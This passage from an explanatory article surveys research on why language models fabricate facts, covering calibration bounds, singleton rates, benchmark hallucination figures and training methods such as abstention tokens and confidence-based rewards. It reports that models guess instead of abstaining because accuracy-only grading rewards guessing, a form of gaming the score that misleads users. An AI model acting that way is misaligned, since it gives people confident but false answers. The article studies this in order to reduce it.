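| Actual rate of errors | 98.7% | 10.0% |

Both bounds are close to the actual rates. The classification error is the same in both columns because neither model can identify the correct date. The second model makes fewer errors only by being badly miscalibrated, which raises its loss by 2.22 nats per text.

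The comparison with classification is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. One reason is that there may be no pattern to learn. In their MIT lecture notes, Kalai and colleagues contrast grammar, which has a compact set of rules, with birthdays, where knowing a thousand people's dates doesn't help predict the next person's.

Another reason is that the model may be badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The tokeniser splits the word into pieces such as "EEP", so the model never processes the separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got the right answer. Some questions, such as what a well-encrypted message contains, are also too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time.

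The argument applies to any model fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. Switching from next-token prediction to masked diffusion would therefore not avoid the bound.

### Why training tends to produce calibration

If δ were large, the bound would be worthless. Kalai and colleagues have a simple reason for expecting it to be small after pretraining. Let A be the set of statements that the classifier accepts. Multiply the model's probabilities for all of them by a number s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss becomes

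L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1) p̂(A))

where p(A) is the share of the source text that falls in A and p̂(A) is the share of the model's output that does. At s = 1, the slope is p̂(A) − p(A), which is δ apart from its sign. If the two shares differ, the model can lower its loss by rescaling slightly.

For example, suppose 60% of the model's output falls in A but only 50% of the text does. Multiplying the probabilities in A by two-thirds and renormalizing lowers the model's share to 50% and cuts the loss by 0.02 nats. Training should find such an easy gain if the network can represent the change.

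A small δ is a weak requirement because it concerns only one threshold. A model that gives every statement the same probability meets it, even if it has learned nothing. This helps the argument because the bound can apply even to a base model that predicts text poorly.

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated comes from plots OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was much worse. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the plots to support their theory, but noted that calibration on four answer options is different from calibration over everything a model might write.

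Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models on open-ended questions. They sampled several answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. In a calibrated model, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

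Models from several families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, were tested on four sets of questions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models tuned to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also reports that instruction tuning made open models overconfident.

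Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation resembles the rescaling argument. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by giving less probability to its most probable answer in those cases. To do that, it must estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing, which is hard when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only one of the explanation's three steps, so most of the support comes from the experiments.

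The calibration argument concerns the loss on new text from the same source as the training text, so it applies best to models that process most of their training text only once and keep encountering new names. The network that Zucchet and colleagues trained on invented biographies was overconfident about people who were not in its training text. This does not contradict the argument, because the training text repeatedly described a fixed set of people, and text about anyone else was not from the same source.

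### Facts that appear only once

If a calibrated model fabricates when it lacks a fact, we can estimate how often it will lack one. Suppose ten training examples give birthdays, with five for Albert Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for two private citizens. Two of the ten examples concern someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. If we remove one example at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject doesn't appear in the other nine. The next example should therefore concern a new person about 20% of the time. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

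Kalai and colleagues apply it to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so the training examples contain no pattern that would help with a new question. They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model whose error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The table uses a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person, and δ = 0.

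| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Subtract the term for sample size | 11.8% | 1.5% |
| Lower bound on errors | 7.7% | 18.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the bound falls below zero and has no force. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient training method that gives a calibrated model with an error rate of at most

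sr − sr/(M + 1) + 13/√N

where M is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. Every birthday has 364 wrong dates, so M is 364 in the example, and the limit is 21.2% for a million examples and 20.1% for 100 million. With enough data, the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve on such facts is therefore close to the singleton rate.

The result applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. A singleton rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model lacks information about 20% of people. Einstein may account for thousands of examples, so the model will rarely get him wrong. If users ask mostly about obscure people, the error rate will be higher than the bound suggests.

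In 2024, Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar bound for models that generate text without a prompt:

err ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300 × |V|/|E| − 7/√N

This version of the bound is useful only when false statements vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points, so the bound gives no information. It works better for facts such as who ate what, where and when, because the number of false combinations is enormous.

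They also pointed out that the singleton rate does not explain the well-known tendency of language models to fabricate references to books and articles. Most real references appear on several web pages, such as the publisher's, the author's and those of various indexes. Few are singletons, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

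### Models that never fabricate

Some models make no errors, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, and the theory has to account for them. That model's δ is close to 1 because writers rarely say this, so the lower bound on its errors falls to nearly zero or below.

A model that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus also makes no errors. If 20% of new text states facts missing from that corpus, the model gives a total probability of 1 to sentences that make up only 80% of new text. This makes δ equal to 0.2, which cancels the bound. The model also gives zero probability to the other 20%, so its loss on new text is infinite. In the lecture notes' version, the training text already contains every valid statement, so the model can be both calibrated and free of errors.

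Both models predict text badly, which fits the theory that a model can avoid fabrication but pretraining pushes it away from doing so. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that fabrication is inevitable, and limit that claim to base models. They note that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and abstain on everything else. Vempala likewise says that post-training could in principle reduce fabrication to zero, although the way developers grade their models works against this.

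The theory also defines truth narrowly. In the 2024 version, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text has some chance of producing, and everything else counts as a fabrication. If the source is Wikipedia, a false sentence that appears there counts as a fact, and a sentence that could never appear there counts as a fabrication even if it is true. Kalai and Vempala write that they could define facts separately without changing their results, though this would take more notation. Both papers still assume error-free training text, so their bounds don't cover the misconception that 80% of writers share. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the text contains errors.

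### Giving up calibration

Since the bound depends on calibration, a developer might hope to stop fabrication by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026) examined this idea in *Innovation*, using the 2024 framework. They defined a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training text. Every fabrication is an innovation in this framework, because the training text contains only facts, and they proved that nearly every innovation is also a fabrication.

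Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of statements absent from the training text. For any η between K/|U| and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − η,

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(η|U|))

If at most one unseen statement in a million is true and η is 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so almost every new statement the model generates is false. The model can spread its output over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, but it has no information about which ones are true. This argument does not depend on calibration.

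The size of the training corpus doesn't appear in the formula either. One of the 2024 bounds weakens as the corpus grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would end fabrication. Kalai and Vempala needed another assumption to rule this out, which Das and Srivastava do not need.

However, the result relies heavily on both papers' assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for sums, where a model that has learnt to add can give a correct answer that appears nowhere in its training text. It is also wrong for known facts stated in new words. For the reworded facts, Das and Srivastava suggest counting a statement as new only if its meaning is far enough from everything in the training text.

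They also tested the link between innovation and fabrication on n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A human and four language models judged whether each generated text could be a review, and the rejection rate closely followed the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about fabrication, because n-gram models often produce nonsense, which is a different kind of failure from a plausible wrong date.

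Das and Srivastava suggest that a model may be able to keep saying new things while fabricating less if someone checks its statements and developers retrain it on the results. This feedback requires information about the world that the training text doesn't contain.

### Fabrication when every fact is in the training data

In all these arguments, the model fabricates because some facts are missing from its training data. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) removes that cause by studying a setting where the training data contain every fact and no errors. The model learns to judge whether a given statement is one of those facts. It even trains on false statements labelled as false, which pretraining doesn't provide, so the only obstacle is limited memory.

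For each statement, the model gives a probability that it is true, and cross-entropy loss measures the errors. Guo and Li proved what the best possible model does when the facts follow no pattern and are a tiny part of all plausible statements. It gives every fact the same high probability. It gives most false statements a probability of zero, but it gives a share q of them exactly the same high probability as the facts. That share depends only on the memory available:

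bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

A model without enough memory to separate every false statement from the facts has to give some false statements the same probability as facts, rather than forgetting some facts or giving doubtful statements a middling probability, as one might expect. Even a middling probability takes memory, because it separates those statements from the facts. Once a model has used memory to separate a false statement, it does better to give that statement zero probability.

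In one experiment, Guo and Li used 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts. There are about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible strings of that length, so storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string. With 10 bits per string, the best model wrongly accepts one false string in 1,024, which is more than 10¹⁸ strings in total.

A stricter threshold can't remove these errors, because any threshold that lets the facts through also lets the accepted false strings through. In the birthday case, by contrast, the model gives each date a low probability, so a program that checked the probabilities could detect the guessing.

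Small transformers trained on the strings behaved roughly as predicted. Most false strings got a probability near zero, but some got probabilities as high as the facts did. The probabilities were more spread out than in the theory, especially when training put little weight on recognising the facts. Guo and Li estimated that the model with one parameter per fact used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum.

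They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters, on either 10,000 invented identification numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, which identify books. These models used 14–22% more than the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but didn't noticeably improve the final trade-off.

Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters may have little memory left for such lists, because language and reasoning compete for the same parameters and have a larger effect on the loss. That is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how much memory a large model devotes to arbitrary facts such as birthdays or book titles. The experiments also tested judgements about single statements, not the writing of text. If Guo and Li are right, letting a model look facts up should help, because it no longer has to store them.

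### Do true statements fit together better than false ones?

Some people still expect good prediction to lead to truth. They argue that true statements fit together, while errors are mostly unrelated to each other. If many people add up the same column of figures, the correct total is likely to be the most common answer, because the mistakes differ. A model that learns the rule of addition can predict the correct totals in many texts, but it would have to memorise each mistake separately.

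Kalai and Vempala accept part of this. Their bounds cover only arbitrary facts, and they see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger.

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the argument directly by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training text, the errors were random. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed the same false rule.

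He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that his program could have produced. A model that matched the frequencies in the text would give the correct solution 50% of this total.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
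| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the truth, and only when the errors were random. Small models also give probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the text, so their low figures don't mean that they preferred errors. With a consistent false rule, no model favoured the truth. The figures for that rule are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter. When both solutions had the same length, the figures ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

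A more common measure makes the preference look much stronger. When Krestnikov compared each correct solution only with the one wrong solution in the text, the largest model preferred the correct one in 87.4% of cases. But a model could give the correct solution a probability of 50% and split the other 50% evenly among 12 possible errors, about 4% each. It would then prefer the correct solution to any single error, even though it has no preference for truth.

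An earlier version of the paper used this measure to claim that models favour the simpler explanation of the data, because using two false rules instead of one raised the score from 47% to 79%. But the correct solution's share of the total hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

Some of his results don't fit a simple pattern. The largest of the small models favoured the truth over one consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in each problem, with a correct share of 55.6%. He has no explanation for this. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 5 points above 50% in one condition, but 7 points below 50% when the model could learn which error to expect.

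Even the 59% doesn't come from the loss itself. Each problem appeared once with the correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so a model that reached the lowest possible loss on this text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. The largest model gave it a higher probability because it had learnt the rules of mathematics better than it had memorised the random errors.

This kind of preference can help only where the truth follows a rule and the errors don't. Many popular misconceptions are more like Krestnikov's false rules, because thousands of writers repeat the same wrong answer. A birthday follows no rule, so a model can't work out the date if it never appeared in the training text.

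## Measuring fabrication and training against it

When a model has no way to work out someone's birthday, its best answer is "I don't know". A useful test of fabrication therefore counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the results of two 2025 OpenAI models on the same short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
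| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Its lead is so small that deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. Per 100 questions, o4-mini would score 24 − 0.05 × 75 = 20.25, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 22 − 0.05 × 26 = 20.7.

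Published "hallucination rates" also use different denominators. Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions. One of the rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, leaves abstentions out of the total. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which describes a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, reports wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

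| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 75% | 26% |
| questions it answered | 76% | 54% |
| questions it did not get right | 99% | 33% |

The last of these measures how often a model makes up an answer when it can't give the correct one. A model that can answer most questions may have a high rate by this measure and still make few errors overall.

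### Rates from TruthfulQA to 2026

Early tests looked at misconceptions more than obscure facts. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular belief. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. These results are consistent with a loss that rewards a model for matching errors that most writers share. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training has since reduced errors of this kind.

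OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, contains 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, such as the years someone held an office. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on it without web search. Their scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of the questions wrongly, Claude Opus 4.5 30%, GPT-5 44% and Grok 4 47%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, at 37%, but it abstained on about a third of the questions, while the others nearly always answered. The models ran on their default settings, so this is not a controlled comparison.

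The AA-Omniscience test has 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and software. An example in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) shows that the test's instructions tell the model it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer, but many models guess anyway. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Published hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained or only partly right |
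|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of these questions correctly, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%, according to second-hand figures from the website Live in the Future. That rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered at most about 39% of all the questions wrongly, down from 49% for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 seems to have made fewer errors because it answered more questions correctly, although it abstained even less than GPT-5.

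### Errors about facts the model can state

A wrong answer on these tests could mean that the model lacked the fact or that it failed to use it. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tried to separate the two with a benchmark called TRAPQA. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, then adds one detail that rules out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The model has to choose between the two names without web search.

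For every question, they also asked the model separately about the deciding detail for each scientist. The last two columns give the share of errors in which the model answered both extra questions correctly.

| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Both facts right, less reasoning | Both facts right, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.50% | 3.15% | 78% | 80% |
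| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 61% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% | 55% | 45% |

Between 36% and 80% of the errors therefore concerned facts that the model could state when asked directly. A model can get an extra question right by luck, so these shares may be somewhat too high. But the models seldom failed both extra questions, and when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors. The worst made errors on 3.38% of questions. Comparisons with Gemini are less reliable because Gemini helped to write the questions.

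Hu and colleagues suggest that an association common in the training text, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, overrides the detail in the prompt. In their simplified model, a frequent enough association produces the wrong answer even if the prompt contains the evidence against it. A simple preference for famous names does not fit the results, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The researchers think links between a person and a particular award, job or field matter more than fame, but they couldn't count these links because the developers have not published the training text.

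The same failure appeared with everyday decisions. In one of TRAPQA's 500 scenarios, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brakes, and the model must decide whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Error rates across the scenarios ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompts contained everything needed to answer correctly, so the errors are hard to attribute to missing facts. TRAPQA requires a choice between two answers, so it doesn't measure abstention or how often models invent details in open-ended writing.

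### Testing the link with singletons

Where a fact is missing, the singleton-rate theorem sets a minimum rate at which a calibrated model fabricates. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; journal version February 2026) tested that relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared.

They used film records of six items: actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They trained two-word models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 records each. Each model then generated another 10,000 records, and any that matched no real film counted as a fabrication. The fabrication rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%. The theorem allows fabrication below the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

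The result supports the predicted trend, but some of the rise may come from the two-word model's short context. Once the model has produced "science fiction", it generates the year without using the title, so it can join the start of one true record to the end of another, even when both films are in its training text. A sample with more singletons also contains more distinct films, which creates more opportunities for such mixtures.

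Miao and Kearns next fine-tuned four pretrained transformers on invented biographies, at singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates led to less fabrication and faster learning. In another experiment, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained the smallest T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. Fabrication fell by roughly 40%.

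Repeating chosen examples makes the model overconfident about them, so when it generates text freely, it produces them more often and is less likely to produce material it is uncertain about. This can lower the fabrication rate even if the model has learnt nothing new. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition, while it kept improving in the model trained without repetition. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where nobody asked for them.

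The 40% figure does not hold for models trained by next-token prediction, as today's chatbots are. In both GPT-2 models, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages had little or no effect in any of the models.

These experiments also don't establish what repetition would do in pretraining. All four transformers had already learnt language from other text, and the new text was biographies written from a few templates. In pretraining, the model learns everything at once, and repeated text takes computation away from other subjects. Including a random 5% of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens ten times instead of once would add about 2.7 trillion tokens. Kalai and colleagues also note that earlier fine-tuning experiments suggest training on new facts can first reduce fabrication and then increase it.

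### What rare facts are good for

Removing singletons could limit a model's ability to make discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model has to put some probability on unseen statements to make discoveries. If each unseen candidate it proposes has a 50% chance of being true, it should produce one discovery for every fabrication. At 10%, it should produce one discovery for every nine fabrications.

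They fine-tuned two open models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, on sets of 10,000 examples with singleton rates from 0 to 100%. A singleton was a combination of elements that appeared only once in the set, such as the only compound of iron and oxygen. The test used materials that entered a database after the training snapshot, and a proposal counted as a discovery only if it matched one exactly. Discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and fabrications rose together.

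Training on the same examples for three or five passes removed the upward trend in discoveries. Extra passes helped when there were few singletons but hurt when there were many. This matters more for chemistry, where known compounds give clues about unknown ones, than for birthdays. Developers who want a model to recite reliable facts may therefore need different training text from those who want it to suggest new materials.

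### Filtering and labelling the text

Filtering can reduce the errors that a model copies from its training text. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. So a very small amount of false text can matter, at least when it was written to mislead. A filter has to recognise such text among billions of pages, which the usual rules and quality scores aren't designed to do.

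Even a perfect filter would not affect the birthday problem. Kalai and colleagues also reject adding more examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text as a solution, because a writer's "I don't know" carries no information about which birthdays the model has failed to store.

Source tags keep the text but mark where it came from. A model can already lower its loss by completing encyclopaedia articles and forum posts differently. A tag at the start of each document, such as "encyclopaedia" or "forum", makes the two easier to tell apart, and a user can then put the encyclopaedia tag in the prompt.

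Tianyu Gao and colleagues tested a version of this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each page's web address before its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out at the end so the model would work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the test scores of ordinary pretraining while using 33% less data. Starting a prompt with an invented address that suggested a quiz site improved scores on general-knowledge questions. These results show that models can use information about sources, but the study didn't measure fabrication. A tag can't supply a missing date, and it might make the model's guess sound more authoritative.

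### An abstention token

Another approach changes the target of the loss. In 2024, Roi Cohen and colleagues added a token meaning "I don't know" to the vocabulary. When the model's prediction is wrong, their training method moves part of the target from the label to this token. If the label keeps a share of 1 − λ, the loss becomes

−(1 − λ) ln q(label) − λ ln q(don't know)

For simplicity, this example fixes λ at 0.4 and covers only people whose birthdays the model cannot know. The abstention token receives 40% of the target every time. The other 60% goes to the actual birthday, which differs from person to person, so across many people it spreads over 365 dates. The loss is lowest when the model gives the abstention token a probability of 40% and each date about 0.16%.

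This also fixes the problem with choosing one token at a time. If dates begin with the month, each month gets a probability of about 5% and the abstention token gets 40%, so a program that picks the most probable token will abstain. When the model has learnt a fact, it predicts correctly, so the target stays on the label.

After Cohen and colleagues continued the pretraining of existing models with this method, the models could express uncertainty where they had previously made mistakes, but they lost a little stored knowledge. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a single wrong prediction isn't enough to determine whether a fact is unknowable or the model would have learnt it with more training. Many next-token errors are also harmless, such as predicting "movie" where the text has "film". The model shouldn't abstain in these cases, so developers have to limit how much probability training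 shifts from ordinary words to the new token.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers try to reduce fabrication mostly in post-training. In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models undermines these efforts.

Let p be the chance that a model's best answer is right. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores none, so guessing is the better strategy even when p is 1/365. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing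 still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

They propose adding a confidence target t to the question itself. The model learns from the prompt that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is zero when p = t. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the average score is 4p − 3.

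| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.0 | abstain |
| 0.75 | 0 | either |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | answer |

(The text of the 2025 paper gives the penalty at this target as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above two-thirds.)

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard seems worth using. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

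| Model | Right, alone | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of one point per error, it raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard helped at every penalty, including zero. For the zero-penalty case, however, Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. They also report that GPT-5-mini overtook the older o4-mini in accuracy once the instructions made clear that guessing carried no penalty.

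This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but weaker evidence that leaderboards cause today's fabrication. Showing that they do would require training otherwise identical models to do well under different scoring rules and comparing them in ordinary use.

### Objections to confidence targets

Users rarely state a confidence target, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model might learn to abstain when the prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. Tests that don't state a penalty are closer to normal use, but the model has to infer how serious an error would be. For example, a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym.

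The three categories are also crude. "Sometime in autumn" may be a useful answer to a question about a birthday, but a grader would have to label it right, wrong or an abstention. The grader would also have to give a single label to a long biography, which might contain forty true statements and one false one. Kalai and colleagues accept these limitations but argue that three categories are better than two.

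A model can follow the rule only if it can estimate its chance of being right. All four models abstained more when the prompt stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, but they still scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. This could be seen as a failure of the proposal, and it also shows the kind of overconfidence that an accuracy score hides.

Finally, a single score has to set how heavily to penalize errors relative to abstentions, and any choice will suit some uses better than others. Publishing the counts of correct answers, errors and abstentions would let readers apply their own penalty. Kalai and colleagues reply that separate measures of fabrication already exist and have had little influence, because developers compete on the main benchmarks.

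### Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers from the model, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above average. Suppose the model's guesses on some question are right 30% of the time. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guesses average 0.3 and abstentions 0, so training makes abstentions rarer. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guesses average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training makes abstentions more common.

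Tong Chen and colleagues used a related reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). A program compares the response with retrieved documents and gives one point only if it finds nothing false. An abstention contains no false claim, so it can still earn the point. In tests on Qwen3 models, fabrication in open-ended answers fell by 39.3%, and wrong answers on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, fell by 44.4%. Scores for mathematics, programming and following instructions did not suffer. The method can't reliably catch a false claim that none of the retrieved documents covers.

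Mehul Damani and colleagues avoided choosing a penalty in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their models state a confidence c with each answer, and the reward is

y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right 30% of the time, a stated confidence of 1 earns 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on average. A confidence of 0.3 earns 0.3 − 0.21, or 0.09, which is the highest average available for that answer. The models became much better calibrated without losing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. An application can then set its own threshold, such as hiding any answer below 75%.

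The theorem on fabrication uses a different kind of calibration, which concerns how closely a model's output matches the source text. A model that states its confidence accurately can withhold most of its guesses, and its output then matches that text poorly. In Kalai and colleagues' account, as Vempala presents it in his talk, post-training should lower both fabrication and the theorem's kind of calibration.

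### Signals of uncertainty inside the model

All these rewards work better if the model already has some information about whether its answer is right. The safeguard with two answers shows that it often does. For GPT-5, the safeguard removed 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 7 right ones. A model tends to give the same answer each time when it has stored the fact, but its guesses tend to vary between attempts. This fits the experiment with invented biographies, in which the model was on average less confident about unfamiliar people.

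Meta used such variation when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. A program took passages from the pretraining text, had the model write questions about them, and sampled several answers to each. If the answers were consistently wrong, the program used a refusal as the training label. This was meant to match the model's refusals to what it had failed to learn, which ordinary text can't do.

Other signals are available before the model has written anything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained a linear probe on each layer's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, then averaged the probes' scores over all layers. Such detectors are usually judged by how often they give a false example a higher falsehood score than a true one, where guessing gets 0.5. On this measure, their method did best of those compared in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with models of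 7 to 32 billion parameters.

Three of the four benchmarks used prompts that gave a statement and asked whether it was true. Only the TruthfulQA part tested the model's own answers, which GPT-5.4 checked for errors. The results therefore provide more evidence about recognising false statements than about predicting a model's own mistakes. Guo and colleagues did not use their detector in training, but a developer could use its score to choose which questions need an abstention as the label. However, training a model directly against a detector may change the internal activity the detector relies on without making the answers more truthful.

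Internal signals are also weakest where the model is confidently wrong. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the questions about scientists. Detectors that used internal activity scored 0.57 to 0.66, and those that used measures of uncertainty scored 0.53 to 0.58. A checker given both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. The comparison is uneven because the profiles contain the answer, but it suggests that some errors need a check against an outside source, since the model's uncertainty barely distinguishes them from correct answers.
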